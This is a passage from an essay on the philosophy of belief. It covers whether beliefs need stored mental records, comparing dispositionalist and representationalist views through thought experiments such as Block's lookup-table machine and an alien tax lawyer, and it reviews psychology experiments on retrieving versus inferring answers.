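Fragmentation fits the case of 112 less naturally. The person hasn't done the sum, and nobody keeps the number's digits in one fragment and the digit rule in another. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* distinguishes fragmentation from an approach on which access to information depends on how people process their representations, and this case looks like a processing problem.

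Elga and Rayo do offer an account of reasoning, though. Whenever someone attends to particular sentences, the obvious logical facts about those sentences become available to her, and she can then use them for other tasks. Suppose Moriarty offers Watson a bet that costs £5 and pays £100 if the following is true: either it is sunny and not windy, or it is sunny; and it is not both windy and sunny; and either it is both sunny and windy, or it is windy. At first Watson thinks that this might be true. Then he takes it in parts:

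1. The clause "either it is sunny and not windy, or it is sunny" is true exactly when it is sunny.
2. The clause "either it is both sunny and windy, or it is windy" is true exactly when it is windy.
3. The sentence therefore requires it to be sunny and windy, but it also says that it is not both.

Watson declines the bet. He understood each part as soon as he attended to it, so he was never logically incompetent. He just hadn't attended to all of them. Elga and Rayo can therefore avoid the problem with chains of obvious steps by requiring a sensible person to respect each obvious step when she is thinking about it, without requiring her to respect all of them at once.

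Schwarz thinks fragmentation is still too crude. He describes himself as a poor chess player who might make a move that lets his opponent checkmate him in two moves. If someone explained the danger, he would already know each fact they mentioned, such as that the bishop could reach a certain square. He can put two or three such facts together but not seven or eight, and he knows of no fragmentation model that explains this.

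Elga and Rayo's account of reasoning seems to explain part of it. Schwarz has to consider the moves one after another, and may make his own move before he has considered enough of them. But to keep their model simple, Elga and Rayo assume that the reasoner has a perfect memory. Real players lose track of the bishop while thinking about the rook, and that may be much of the reason why seven facts are so much harder to combine than two.

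### How many tasks are enough?

We need a rule for getting from an access table to what someone believes. Elga and Rayo reject the obvious one, that a person believes whatever appears in at least one row, because of what it implies about someone stuck on a crossword clue for a word ending in "mt". In the row for writing an essay, she is confident that "dreamt" is an English word with that spelling. In the row for the crossword, the model assigns this a low probability. The rule would therefore make her confident both that there is such a word and that there isn't. Requiring the information to appear in every row would be no better, because she would then not believe that "dreamt" is a word at all.

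The rule about a single row would also count many skills as beliefs. To turn right, competent cyclists usually begin by steering slightly to the left, but most would tell a learner the opposite. Elga and Rayo also mention a patient with brain damage who could not say what angle a slot was at or hold up a card at the same angle. When asked to post the card through the slot, she turned it correctly as she reached out. She could use the information for that movement but apparently for nothing else.

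Elga and Rayo suggest attributing a belief to someone if her access table predicts enough of what people ordinarily expect from a person with that belief. This is close to Crimmins's test, except that the access table lists the tasks explicitly.

A person already believes an unstored proposition if she is ready to use it in enough of the situations where it would normally matter, without stopping to work it out. Of these boundaries, this one fits the examples best. By this standard, Cynthia believes that there is beer in the house. A contestant who has never thought about 900 planets believes that there are fewer than that, since a headline to the contrary would startle her. Watson doesn't believe the answer to Moriarty's problem, and the mathematician of 1950 did not believe Fermat's Last Theorem. Lewis was in between believing and not believing that the railway ran east–west, much as Schwitzgebel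 says Juliet is about racial equality.

"Enough" is vague, and nobody has found a principled way to make it precise. Jack could deliver a letter addressed to Beatrice Ogden, but he couldn't call her name through the door of 23-H. We can describe exactly what he can do without knowing whether to say he believes Beatrice Ogden lives there, and for most purposes that description is more useful than an answer to the question.

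The answer can also depend on how we divide up the tasks. If we give every situation its own row, the table becomes a long list of things the person would do, and critics such as Aaron Norby object that such a list explains nothing. If we use only a few broad rows, we lose the difference between Jack's two questions. Elga and Rayo recommend balancing predicting as much as possible with keeping the table reasonably systematic. They leave open whether each person has one correct table or only more and less useful ones.

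No sharp line separates using a fact from stopping to work it out. A baker who packs cakes in boxes of three might look at an order for 112 and do the division in her head before she fetches a smaller box for the last cake. After twenty years, she might reach for the smaller box as soon as she sees the number. At some point in those years, she presumably came to believe that 112 is not divisible by 3 without having to work it out, but it would be hard to say when.

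## Is a stored record necessary for belief?

Cynthia is ready to act as if there is beer in the house, and an observer can find this out without knowing what her brain contains. Dispositionalists think such readiness is all there is to believing. Representationalists think it is only a sign of belief, and that in the central cases, believing something means having a record of it in the mind. Representationalism is probably the dominant view in recent academic philosophy, according to *The Nature of Belief From a Philosophical Perspective* (2022), which itself defends dispositionalism.

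### Beliefs as causes

In 2018 the philosophers Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum criticized Schwitzgebel's dispositionalism, partly on the ground that beliefs cause actions. Like Fodor, they argue that a disposition to fetch beer does nothing until a mental event triggers it, and that the natural candidate for this event is the activation of a representation.

As Ludwig explains in his lecture slides *Dispositionalism, Yay!*, this leaves dispositionalists with two options. They can say that the cause is whatever underlies the dispositions. If that is a brain state, it probably varies so much between believers that no general law could describe it. If it is a psychological state, it is presumably a representation, and the representationalist is right. Or they can deny that beliefs cause anything. But Schwitzgebel accepts that people use beliefs as premises, and drawing a conclusion from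 a premise is a causal process.

Schwitzgebel's *Two-Layer Metaphysics* (2024) distinguishes what makes it true that someone has a belief from the inner structures that cause them to have it. An extravert's brain explains her energy and sociability, but being an extravert is just tending to act and react as extraverts do. Similarly, evolution requires only heritable traits that affect reproductive success, and genes are how organisms on Earth inherit them. Schwitzgebel can therefore accept that stored records cause Cynthia to go to the kitchen, while denying that her belief consists in having them.

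Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum reject this compromise. They hold that if representations best explain the characteristic features of belief, then beliefs are relations to representations. That would follow if the explanation had to be the same for every possible believer, but different creatures can have the same ability for different reasons. Feathers, for example, are part of the best explanation of how pigeons fly, although bats fly without them.

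### The psychological evidence

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum also cite experiments that they think dispositionalism cannot explain:

- *Sorting.* Jerome Bruner and his colleagues reported in 1956 that people are quicker and more accurate at picking out "spades and clubs" from a pack than "cards that are not diamonds and not hearts". The two instructions select the same cards, but the second contains negations, which take extra effort to process.
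- *Dissonance.* In 1959 Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith had people do a dull task and then tell the next participant that it was fun. Those who received $1 for this later said they had enjoyed the task more than those who received $20. On the usual explanation, they were uncomfortable at having lied for almost nothing, and relieved the discomfort by changing their minds about the task.
- *The sleeper effect.* People who reject a message because they distrust its source sometimes find it more convincing weeks later.
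- *Priming.* After reading "doctor", people recognise "nurse" as a word faster than they recognise "tree".
- *Unconscious inference.* In a 2012 experiment, people read "If there is a 3 then there is an 8". When a 3 then flashed up too briefly for them to notice, they responded faster to an 8. Flashing the 8 did not make them faster with the 3.

The sorting and inference experiments are good evidence that people use structured representations, and that the form of a representation affects what they do with it. But the experimenters had just given participants the relevant sentence, so neither result shows how people keep a belief they are not using. Priming shows that memory links related concepts, but "doctor" could bring "nurse" to mind for someone who had no particular belief about either.

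The dissonance experiment concerns how beliefs affect one another, and its result is less secure than it once seemed. A 2024 replication by dozens of laboratories did not confirm a related prediction, that students who freely agree to write an essay against their own opinion will change that opinion more than students who have no choice.

The sleeper effect is the best evidence for storage, because something must preserve the message during the weeks when people aren't thinking about it. The usual explanation is that people remember the message better than they remember its source. But this explanation also suggests that they stored the message while they disbelieved it, so storing a proposition is not enough for believing it. Mandelbaum would question whether they only disbelieved it, because he thinks people may automatically believe what they read, even when they consciously reject it.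 If so, the stored message was an unrecognised belief from the start.

Dispositionalism does not itself explain any of these findings. Schwitzgebel would say it doesn't need to, because a theory of the mechanism should explain them.

### Four theses about records

Schwitzgebel's main targets are Fodor and Mandelbaum, whose position he calls "industrial-strength" representationalism. *Representational Realism and the Problem of Tacit Belief* lists four theses that he thinks this position is committed to. The list comes from his chapter in *The Nature of Belief* (Oxford University Press, April 2026).

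| Thesis | What it implies about Cynthia |
|---|---|
| **Presence** | If she believes that there is beer in the fridge, then in the standard case her mind contains a representation with that content. |
| **Discreteness** | The representation is either there or not there. Cases in between are brief or rare. |
| **Kinematics** | She goes to the kitchen because this belief interacts with her desire for a beer, and the contents of the two states (or features of the mind that correspond to those contents) explain why they have this effect. |
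| **Specificity** | Particular representations sent her there, as opposed to others with nearly the same content. |

Presence is hard to defend if most of Cynthia's billion beliefs about beer are tacit. Schwitzgebel's objection to the last two theses, the "Problem of Causal Specification", concerns which records cause her to get up from the sofa. She might have retrieved the record that there is beer in the fridge, that there is Lucky Lager in the fridge door, or that there are at least three cheap beers in the usual place. According to specificity, exactly one of the possible sets of records caused her to get up. If her husband said that she went to the kitchen because she believed there was beer in the fridge, someone with a perfect brain scanner might have to tell him that he was wrong, and that the cause was her belief about Lucky Lager. Schwitzgebel finds this absurd. He thinks her action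 has no single, exactly correct explanation of this kind, just as no single true sentence could state the cause of the First World War.

Sometimes, though, it does make sense to ask which record someone used. Suppose Cynthia watched her husband move the beer from the fridge door to the bottom shelf, but the next day she still reaches for it in the door. She has presumably used an old record instead of the new one. The example supports identifying one record as the cause when the records would lead her to do different things. It gives no reason to think that one of a thousand equivalent descriptions of the beer was the real cause.

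### Fading and conflicting beliefs

The objection to discreteness is that people often lose beliefs gradually. Suppose you had a university friend called Konstantin. At the time you could name him instantly. Twenty years later you need a moment's effort, or a list of names to choose from. After another twenty years, you can identify the name only if someone reminds you of a memorable incident. There seems to be no day on which you stopped believing that he was called Konstantin. A dispositionalist can say that you lost the relevant dispositions one by one, and that for much of the time you were in between believing and not believing it.

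Moore and Botterill (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, reply that your record of the name may have survived while you gradually lost access to it. They also argue that Schwitzgebel's examples of in-between belief have different causes, which his account leaves out. Antonio, for instance, feels sure in church that there is a higher power, but doesn't defend this in debates. He probably has conflicting beliefs that guide him in different settings. Ben, who drove towards the closed bridge, may have had only one belief about it, plus a habit that operated independently of that belief. Moore and Botterill compare such cases to blindsight, in which people with damage to the visual part of the brain say they cannot see an object but can still walk around it.

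These differences matter to anyone who wants to change what the person does. A hint might help you recall Konstantin's name, and a note on the steering wheel might have stopped Ben, but a reminder would not help Antonio, because he has forgotten nothing. If we knew only that each case partly fitted the pattern for a belief, we would not know what to do. A full enough description of each person's dispositions would include how they respond to hints, but the representationalist can also explain why their responses differ.

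Ludwig reports Schwitzgebel's answer about forgetting with the example of a student who slowly forgets a passage of the Chinese philosopher Mengzi. Unless people never lose records, her record of the passage must disappear at some moment. If the former student sincerely says she doesn't know what was in the passage, and can almost never recall it, it is hard to accept that she still believes it just because some trace remains in her brain.

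Moore and Botterill largely agree with the second point. They say that having a representation doesn't settle what someone "really believes", because the representation may affect only one part of the mind, or have an effect only once in a lifetime. This is sensible, but it concedes a good deal to Schwitzgebel. If two people can have the same record and only one of them clearly has the belief, then they differ in what each can do with the record, which is what Schwitzgebel proposed to look at.

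### Belief as a pattern of dispositions

In *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* (2000), Schwitzgebel set out to improve Ryle's account of belief by adding dispositions to have conscious experiences and to draw conclusions. He applies his account to the belief that plaid dungarees are hideous in *Superficialism about Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”*. Someone who believes this will tend to say so if asked, refuse to wear them, feel revolted at the sight of them, and think less of the taste of a friend who buys a pair. All of this holds only if nothing interferes. She may, for example, keep quiet to spare the friend's feelings. She has the belief if she fits the overall pattern, or *dispositional profile*, well enough. Schwitzgebel's *Dispositionalism vs. Representationalism* (2022) allows the profile to come from either common sense or science.

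Moore and Botterill object that most beliefs have no such profile, because what people do also depends on their other beliefs and their desires. Socrates, for example, drank hemlock although he believed it would kill him. Examples like umbrellas and beer make profiles look plausible only because most people want to stay dry and many like beer. Someone who believes it is 6.30 a.m. may leap out of bed or go back to sleep. Someone who believes the rocks under her feet contain lithium may do nothing about it for years, until manufacturers urgently need lithium for batteries. Moore and Botterill compare Schwitzgebel's approach with defining the distance between two places by the time it takes to travel between them by each means of transport. In their view, a belief is information that people can use in endlessly many ways.

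Schwitzgebel can include some of these unusual uses in the profile. A woman who wants to put off a suitor might choose plaid dungarees because she thinks they are hideous, and Schwitzgebel says that her disposition to do so is part of what her belief consists in. But nobody could list all such dispositions. We recognise that this one belongs to the profile because we already understand the belief and can work out how it would combine with her wish to put off the suitor. A reader of *Two-Layer Metaphysics* raised the case of a man who knows when his taxes are due but doesn't care. In reply, Schwitzgebel defended his use of qualifications like "if he wanted to file on time", but admitted some sympathy with the criticism that they are "too hand-wavy".

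Moore and Botterill's argument is less convincing for beliefs with little practical use. They suggest that the belief that Napoleon died on St Helena might involve nothing more than a disposition to say so when one wants to be informative. But a person with this belief would also infer that he died on an island, and would be surprised to see a plaque in Paris marking "the house where Napoleon died". Neither the inference nor the surprise depends much on what she wants.

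### Ruling out possibilities

Robert Stalnaker's account of belief can explain why Socrates drank the hemlock without assuming a stored list of beliefs. In *Inquiry* (1984), he defined belief and desire together. Roughly, to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy your desires, whatever they are, if that belief and your other beliefs were true. Socrates wanted to submit to his sentence, and if the cup contained hemlock, drinking from it was a way to do that. The same belief would have led someone who wanted to live to refuse the cup.

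Stalnaker, like Hintikka, treats believing as ruling out possibilities. On this view, someone who believes that the Solar System has eight planets has ruled out every possible world in which it has a different number, including those in which it has 900 or more. She doesn't need a separate record of the belief that it has fewer than 900 planets, because that belief is already included in the first.

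The problem is that this again makes people logically omniscient, so everyone believes that 112 is not divisible by 3. Stalnaker suggested that people who seem ignorant of mathematics are really unsure what certain sentences mean. That seems wrong in this case, since someone can fully understand "112 is not divisible by 3" before adding up the digits. He also divided a person's beliefs into separate states, much like Lewis's fragments, but this doesn't help with a single truth that holds in every possible world.

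Stalnaker's own example of William III raises a different difficulty. In 1700 the king believed that England could avoid a war with France. Avoiding any war with France would mean avoiding a nuclear one, but it would be strange to say that William believed England could avoid a nuclear war. He lacked the concept, and so could not have used the proposition for anything. His case differs from that of someone who has never considered whether there are fewer than 900 planets but would be startled to read that there are not.

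### Maps and other formats

According to map theories, belief requires a stored record, but each belief need not have its own. Sharing a record can save a lot of storage. A flat map with 100 landmarks needs only 200 coordinates, two for each landmark, to fix the distances between all 4,950 pairs. Moving one landmark can change its distance to all 99 others.

Moore and Botterill accept maps as one format for beliefs, and think there are others. People know what their friends look like, but a verbal description of a friend would usually fit many strangers too. People also have beliefs about how coffee smells and how a native speaker of their language sounds. If this is right, a search for stored sentences would miss much of what people believe.

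Maps have trouble with vague beliefs as well as with inconsistent ones like Lewis's about the street and the railway. Suppose a traveller believes only that there is a well "some way north" of the river. To put the well on her map, she has to give it a particular location, which is more than she believes. She could draw a smudge instead, but she would need a further convention to show whether the smudge means that the well is very wide or that it has an exact location she doesn't know. An ordinary map also can't show that either there is a well north of the river or the guide was lying.

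The opposite problem is that maps contain too much. As Schwitzgebel points out, a map that contains a triangle implies that the triangle's angles add up to 180 degrees, but a person who had never studied geometry would not believe this just because she had the map. Map theorists therefore have to say which of the facts on a map its owner can use.

### Kaye's middle position

Kaye defines believing something as being disposed, whenever a representation with that content is active, to use it both in drawing conclusions and in deciding what to do. He requires both uses because people draw conclusions from suppositions they would never act on, and they act on desires, which are not premises about how things are.

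Kaye argues that storage is not sufficient for belief. He gives the example of a man who has lost his Christian faith but whose memory still contains the sentence "Jesus changed water into wine". The man has not retrieved the sentence for years, and would reject it if he did. Kaye thinks the man no longer believes it, because he isn't disposed to act on it, assert it or reason from it. This seems right, and Schwitzgebel would agree.

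To show that a belief doesn't need its own record, Kaye imagines two people, Romulus and Remus. Romulus has a stored record for each of his beliefs. Remus has stored different sentences, from which he infers the same contents on exactly the occasions when Romulus retrieves them. For example, Romulus might have stored that the bakery is shut on Mondays, while Remus has stored that every shop in the village is shut on Mondays and that the bakery is a shop in the village. Apart from this difference in storage, the two men say, do and think the same things. Remus uses his stored sentences only for these inferences. A strict storage theorist would therefore have to say that Romulus has many beliefs and Remus has none, which Kaye finds wildly implausible.

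The example is a convincing reason to reject presence, but Remus still depends on records. If he forgot that the bakery was in the village, he would start turning up there on Mondays. So Kaye has shown that people can believe things they have not stored in that form, but not that they could believe things without having stored anything.

Kaye's definition must also exclude the man who talks too loudly at dinner. If the thought "I am talking too loudly" came to him, he would use it at once by lowering his voice, so he seems to have the disposition that Kaye describes. Kaye recognises that he must distinguish beliefs from dispositions to acquire them. A natural amendment would require that the person also produce the representation, or act as if she had, when the matter came up. Cynthia meets this requirement because she offers a beer to a guest who says he is thirsty, without anyone having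 to suggest the thought to her. The man at dinner fails it because he has kept talking too loudly despite having every opportunity to lower his voice.

### The alien tax lawyer

Romulus and Remus differ only in what they have stored. *Two-Layer Metaphysics* describes a believer, Rudolfo, who might have nothing in common with us on the inside. He arrives from Alpha Centauri, learns English and finds work as a tax attorney. He eats whole oak trees and naps at the bottom of lakes, but is otherwise easy to understand. Schwitzgebel stipulates that Rudolfo also has the conscious experiences we would expect. He files his clients' returns by 15 April, worries when one might be late, and concludes that a client who filed on 1 April met the deadline.

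It seems obvious that Rudolfo believes taxes are due on 15 April. Schwitzgebel asks representationalists whether we would need to dissect or scan him to be sure. If they say no, having the right dispositions is enough for belief, and their requirement about inner structure is unnecessary. If they say yes, we don't yet know whether he believes anything about taxes, which contradicts common sense. And if the scan showed that he had the "wrong" structure, we would need a new word for what he shares with human tax lawyers. Schwitzgebel thinks this new word would be more useful than "belief" and would express what we had meant by "belief" all along.

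Representationalists have a better answer than either of these. Moore and Botterill say that dispositions are evidence of beliefs because beliefs help to cause those dispositions. Rudolfo's conduct might then be such good evidence of inner representations that nobody would need to check for them, just as nobody needs to open the bonnet to be sure that a car moving uphill has some source of power. The requirement for representations would still exclude anything that behaved like Rudolfo but had no representations that played the right role. It is harder to say whether we should exclude such a thing.

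### Block's machine

Ned Block described one in "Psychologism and Behaviorism" (1981). His machine exchanges typed messages with a judge for up to an hour, as follows:

1. Before the test, programmers write out every sensible conversation that could take place in an hour, and store them all in the machine.
2. The judge types a line. The machine searches for the stored conversations that begin with exactly that line, picks one, and prints its second line.
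3. The judge types another line. The machine searches for conversations that begin with the three lines so far, and prints the fourth line of one of them.
4. They continue like this until the hour is up.

Nobody could build Block's machine. Even if the judge typed only forty lines and had only a hundred sensible choices for each, the machine would need replies for 100⁴⁰ = 10⁸⁰ different series of lines, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. But Block's argument requires only that we can understand how the machine would work.

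Suppose the judge asks whether the Solar System has fewer than 900 planets. The machine prints "Yes" without comparing eight with 900. It has a separate entry for the question about 901 planets, and others for every number the judge has time to type. A system that stored every answer separately would work like this. Block thought the machine had no more intelligence than a toaster, and it doesn't seem to believe anything about planets either.

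If so, no amount of storage is sufficient for belief. Most representationalists can accept this, because they require records to play the right role. The machine contains the sentence "There are eight planets" a vast number of times, but it only prints the sentence and never uses it as a premise. On Kaye's account, too, the machine lacks the belief, because it has no processes of inference or decision that could use a representation. By contrast, if an astronomer discovered a ninth planet, a person with a mental map of the Solar System could add one mark, while the machine's programmers would have to correct an enormous number of stored conversations.

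Theories based only on behaviour have more trouble. Schwitzgebel notes that on behaviourist and interpretationist views, even a solid piece of balsa wood would believe that plaid dungarees are hideous if it always acted and reacted like someone who did. Someone who judged only by conversation would likewise have to say that Block's machine had beliefs. If they also required bodily actions, a robot could meet that requirement with a larger table, which listed a movement for every possible history of input from its cameras and microphones. Stalnaker's definition might include this robot too, because it mentions only how a believer is disposed to act. He also required a believer's state to depend in the right way on how the world is, but the robot might meet this requirement as well, because its place in the table would depend on what its cameras had detected.

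Defenders of these theories can reply that such a machine is physically impossible, so behaviour remains a reliable guide to belief in anything we could meet. That is a good reason to trust behaviour as evidence, but behaviour is reliable here only because a machine of feasible size couldn't look up so many answers. It would have to reuse the same information and work some answers out. Since the inner workings explain why the behaviour is good evidence, it is harder to maintain that they are irrelevant to belief.

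Schwitzgebel can exclude the machine on other grounds, because it presumably has no conscious experiences, and on his account something without any could be at most a borderline believer. That verdict is plausible, but the reason for it may be wrong. Suppose surgeons operate on Rudolfo and find nothing inside him but an enormous table, which determines his experiences as well as his movements. He has never worked out whether a client met the deadline. Each time, an entry in the table produced the right words and a feeling of having thought about it. The cognitive dispositions in Schwitzgebel's account don't exclude Rudolfo, because Schwitzgebel ultimately defines them in terms of behaviour and experience. So the account implies that Rudolfo still believes taxes are due on 15 April.

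Some people will accept that. Anyone who doesn't must think that belief requires something of the believer's internal workings, though not necessarily a sentence in the head or a separate record for each belief. Kaye's requirement that the believer reason with what it represents excludes the table and allows both Romulus and Remus to have beliefs. Rudolfo's clients don't need to worry about the difference, because a table that could get him through a single tax season would be too large to fit inside the Solar System.

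## Experiments on whether people retrieve an answer or work it out

People may give the same answer whether they retrieve it or work it out. Schwitzgebel argues in *Representational Realism and the Problem of Tacit Belief*, posted in November 2025, that no evidence sharply separates stored beliefs from tacit ones. He doubts that brain scans would settle this better than reaction times. A scan might show activity in regions associated with explicit inference, but those regions could be active for many other reasons while someone thinks about, say, their fridge.

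Psychologists have timed people's answers to simple questions since the 1960s. They have good evidence that people retrieve some answers and work out others, but they have had much less success in determining which answers people retrieve.

### Canaries, birds and animals

The best-known experiment is from 1969, by Allan Collins and Ross Quillian. Quillian had designed a computer model of memory that saved space by recording each property only once, at the most general category that has it. The record for canaries includes that they can sing. It doesn't include that they can fly, because the record for birds covers that, or that they have skin, because the record for animals does. Links connect canaries to birds and birds to animals. To find out whether a canary has skin, the model does the following:

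1. It goes to the record for canaries and finds nothing about skin.
2. It follows the link to birds and finds nothing there either.
3. It follows the link to animals, finds that they have skin, and answers "yes".

The model can also handle exceptions. The record for penguins says that they can't fly, and this overrides the general record for birds.

Collins and Quillian reasoned that if human memory works the same way, people should need more time for each extra link. They showed people short sentences and timed how long they took to press a button for "true" or "false". Sentences like "a canary can sing" took about 1.31 seconds on average, those like "a canary can fly" took 1.38, and those like "a canary has skin" took 1.47. Times for sentences about categories also increased, from about 1.16 seconds for "a canary is a bird" to 1.24 for "a canary is an animal".

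If Collins and Quillian were right, they measured the difference that Schwitzgebel says nobody has found. The belief that canaries can sing would be stored, the belief that they have skin would be tacit, and the extra 0.16 seconds would be the time people took to derive the second belief. Okabayashi and Amemiya (1993) compared such times again in *Retrieval Time from Semantic Memory*, and their results mostly fitted Collins and Quillian's network.

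### Other reasons for a slow answer

In 1972 Carol Conrad proposed a simpler explanation, that people may be quick to agree that canaries sing because they strongly associate canaries with singing. She asked people to describe canaries, birds, animals and so on, and counted how often they mentioned each property. People tended to mention a property most often for the word Collins and Quillian had placed it close to. When Conrad separated the two factors, strength of association predicted response times much better than the number of links did. It seems that if people often come across a fact about something, they may store it with that thing even though they could infer it.

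Lance Rips, Edward Shoben and Edward Smith found a different problem with Collins and Quillian's model in 1973. People were faster to confirm that a bear is an animal than that it is a mammal, whereas the model predicts the reverse because mammals are a kind of animal. They were also faster to agree that a robin is a bird than that a goose is, though in the model each is one link away from "bird". People's judgments of how closely related the two things were predicted the times better than the number of links did. In other experiments, relatedness slowed people down when the sentence was false. They took longer to reject "all stones are gems" than "all typhoons are wheats", presumably because stones and gems have more in common.

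Smith, Shoben and Rips then proposed that people store a list of features with each concept and compare the lists. To decide whether an Airedale is an animal, someone might check that Airedales move, breathe and reproduce. Hampton (1997) points out that in a pure version of this view, "has legs" is stored with each concept, while "is a bird" is computed afresh each time. In Collins and Quillian's network, people store "is a bird" and infer many of the properties. Both sides had reaction times to support them but disagreed about which beliefs people store, and this disagreement supports Schwitzgebel's charge.

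### Teaching people a hierarchy from scratch

One reason for the deadlock is that nobody knows what a participant has already learned about canaries. Murphy, Hampton and Milovanovic (2012), in *Semantic Memory Redux*, avoided this problem by teaching New York University students made-up categories. In one experiment, 22 students memorised 16 sentences such as "All ZIMs are HOBNIKs", "All HOBNIKs are FACNERs" and "All FACNERs are SUPs". They then judged whether sentences were true, including some they had never seen but could infer, such as "All ZIMs are SUPs".

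The students took 3.3 seconds on average to confirm a sentence they had memorised, 5.3 seconds if they had to join two sentences, and 6.9 seconds if they had to join three. Their accuracy fell from 87 per cent for memorised sentences to just under 70 per cent for the others. The important comparison is between joining two sentences and joining three, because people would be expected to be fastest with memorised sentences anyway. The extra 1.6 seconds is good evidence that the students were working through the links.

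In three other experiments, students learned equivalent hierarchies in other ways, and the pattern disappeared or went into reverse.

| What the students learned | Effect of more links on the time to confirm a sentence |
|---|---|
| **Coloured shapes**, in which, for example, everything green was large | No reliable effect |
| **Cartoon bugs**, with names for categories at four levels | Fastest for the most distant categories |
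| **A tree diagram** of the category names, with no bugs | Fastest for the most distant categories |
| **Separate sentences**, each linking one name to the next | Slower with each link |

Murphy and colleagues think the students found a different shortcut in each of the first three experiments. With the shapes, the students seem to have recalled individual examples, since they took longer over questions about larger groups. With the bugs, they could compare features. All the bugs in one of the broadest categories were angular and had nothing else in common, so the students had only one feature to check. With the diagram, they could remember whether a name was on the left or right side of the tree.

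Murphy and colleagues conclude that people can infer facts through a chain of categories, but avoid doing so when they have a quicker method. Storing the same information several times may be worthwhile if memory is plentiful and speed matters. People still need inference for anything new. If a friend tells you she has bought a muffelet, a kind of dog you have never heard of, you won't be puzzled when she complains that it chewed her slippers. You can't have stored anything about muffelets, so you must be relying on what you know about dogs.

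The students learned everything in a single session, whereas people learn about real animals over many years. Murphy and colleagues doubt that more time would make the students use the links. They expect marine biologists, for example, to rely less on inference about killer whales as they become more familiar with the animals.

### Answers that people have probably never heard

In 1980, Cameron Camp, Roy Lachman and Janet Lachman asked people general-knowledge questions. They expected people to retrieve some answers directly and to infer others. A direct question might ask for a boxer's former name, while an inference question might ask which horror-film character would starve in northern Sweden in midsummer. Most people have never heard that Dracula would, but they may know that he comes out only at night and that the summer sun there hardly sets. People took longer to answer the inference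 questions, as we would expect if they had to retrieve several facts and combine them.

This design largely avoids Conrad's objection, because few people have any association between Dracula and Sweden. But the two sets of questions also differ in wording and difficulty, and the experimenters had to judge in advance which answers people had stored. Someone who had heard the question about Sweden as a riddle, or had worked it out the day before, could retrieve the answer.

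### Judging plausibility instead of searching

Lynne Reder's experiments suggested that people don't always search their memory for an answer before trying to infer or calculate it. Until the 1980s, psychologists generally accepted that people search memory first and use inference or calculation only as a back-up, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Factors that Affect Strategy Selection in Question Answering*.

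In 1982 she had people read short stories. In one, the heir to a hamburger chain worries that his wife married him for his money, and refuses to give up French fries, which he gets for free. One group then judged whether particular sentences had appeared in the stories, while another judged whether the sentences were plausible, given the stories. For instance, it is plausible that the heir got his fries from the family business, though the story doesn't say so.

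Reder and Schunn, in *Bringing Together the Psychometric and Strategy Worlds*, report that people asked to recognise exact sentences they had read often went by plausibility instead, while those asked to judge whether a sentence was plausible often searched their memory for it. Both groups relied more on plausibility as time passed. Those judging plausibility even answered faster two days after reading than straight afterwards, presumably because they had stopped looking for the exact sentence first.

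This makes reaction times harder to interpret. Collins and Quillian assumed that an inferred answer takes longer than a stored one. But Connell and Keane (2004) note that once people's memory for the exact words has faded, judging plausibility is an efficient alternative to a more demanding search. A fast answer may therefore be the inferred one. The use of inference also doesn't show that there is no stored record. A participant might still have had the sentence about the fries in memory when she decided not to look for it.

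Reder also found that people adjust their method to what has been working. In experiments published in 1987, people searched their memory more when the story had more often explicitly stated or contradicted the sentences they were asked about. In 1988 she mixed questions about a story people had just read with questions about one they had read two days earlier. People tended to retrieve answers about the new story and infer answers about the old one. They couldn't know which kind of question was coming next, so something in the question itself must have guided their choice.

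### Feeling that the answer is there

In *To Calculate or Not to Calculate* (1997), Schunn, Reder and colleagues gave 25 people a long series of arithmetic problems. Half were multiplications and half used an invented operation called "sharp". To work out 52 sharp 34, you add the first digits (8), add the second digits (6), multiply the two sums together and then by three (144), and keep the last two digits (44).

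Participants had 0.85 seconds to choose whether to retrieve an answer or calculate it. They then had to start answering within 1.4 seconds if they chose to retrieve it, but had 20 seconds if they chose to calculate. A correct answer from memory earned 50 points, and a correct calculation only 5. At first everyone had to calculate, but many problems came up repeatedly, so people gradually learned the answers.

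For some problems, however, the experimenters usually cleared the screen as soon as the participant had chosen a method. People saw these problems repeatedly but were allowed to answer them only two times in seven. They should seldom choose retrieval for these problems if they choose it because they have already glimpsed an answer, but should choose it more often with each viewing if they go by how familiar the question looks. The results supported the familiarity explanation, and a second experiment found the same effect when people had become familiar with the problems a day earlier.

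In a similar but earlier experiment, in 1992, Reder and Frank Ritter switched the operation in a familiar problem, for example from addition to multiplication. People were as likely to think they knew the answer to the new problem as to the familiar one, though they had never worked it out.

The feeling is still useful. In Reder and Ritter's experiment, people's choice to retrieve or calculate an answer usually predicted whether they could retrieve it. But the feeling is weak evidence that a particular belief was already there. Shah and Velleman suggested that people can discover what they already believe by noticing their first response to a question. Someone whose first response to the claim about Jakarta and the breadbox is "I knew that" may be reacting to the familiarity of the two things rather than to a stored comparison.

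### Answering "no" because nothing comes to mind

Collins later studied how people reason when they know only part of what they need. In Collins (1978), in *Fragments of a Theory of Human Plausible Reasoning*, he analysed people's answers to everyday questions and found that some of their inferences depended on what they knew about their own knowledge. Gentner and Collins (1981), in *Studies of inference from lack of knowledge*, give the example of a man who was certain that he had never shaken hands with Richard Nixon. When they asked how he knew, he laughed and said, "It's not something that one would forget." His reasoning seems to have been:

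1. I have no memory of shaking hands with Nixon.
2. If I had done it, I would remember.
3. So I have never done it.

To test what makes this inference stronger, Gentner and Collins gave 14 students short stories and asked them to rate how likely various events were, from −5 (certainly not) to +5 (certainly). In one story, a niece remembers seeing an oriole and a starling but doesn't remember ever seeing a robin. The students rated how likely it was that she had seen a robin and forgotten.

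The average rating was 1.26 when the stories didn't mention what the character remembered, and −0.78 when the character couldn't remember the event. The students gave more weight to a lack of memory in an expert (−1.46) than in a novice (−0.10). They also gave more weight to forgetting something memorable. The average fell from 2.39 to −0.97 for memorable items such as a robin, but only from 0.12 to −0.59 for less memorable ones such as a wren.

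Gentner and Collins then asked how people judge whether someone knows enough about a subject for a gap in their memory to count as evidence. They expected students to go by how many similar things the character could recall, so that failing to remember a robin would count for more if the character remembered five other birds instead of two. Instead, the rating fell more when the character remembered two similar things (1.32 points) than when the character remembered five (0.63 points). How people judge their own expertise is therefore still unclear. The students in both experiments were judging fictional characters, so their ratings show that they accept this kind of inference but not how often they use it on their own memories.

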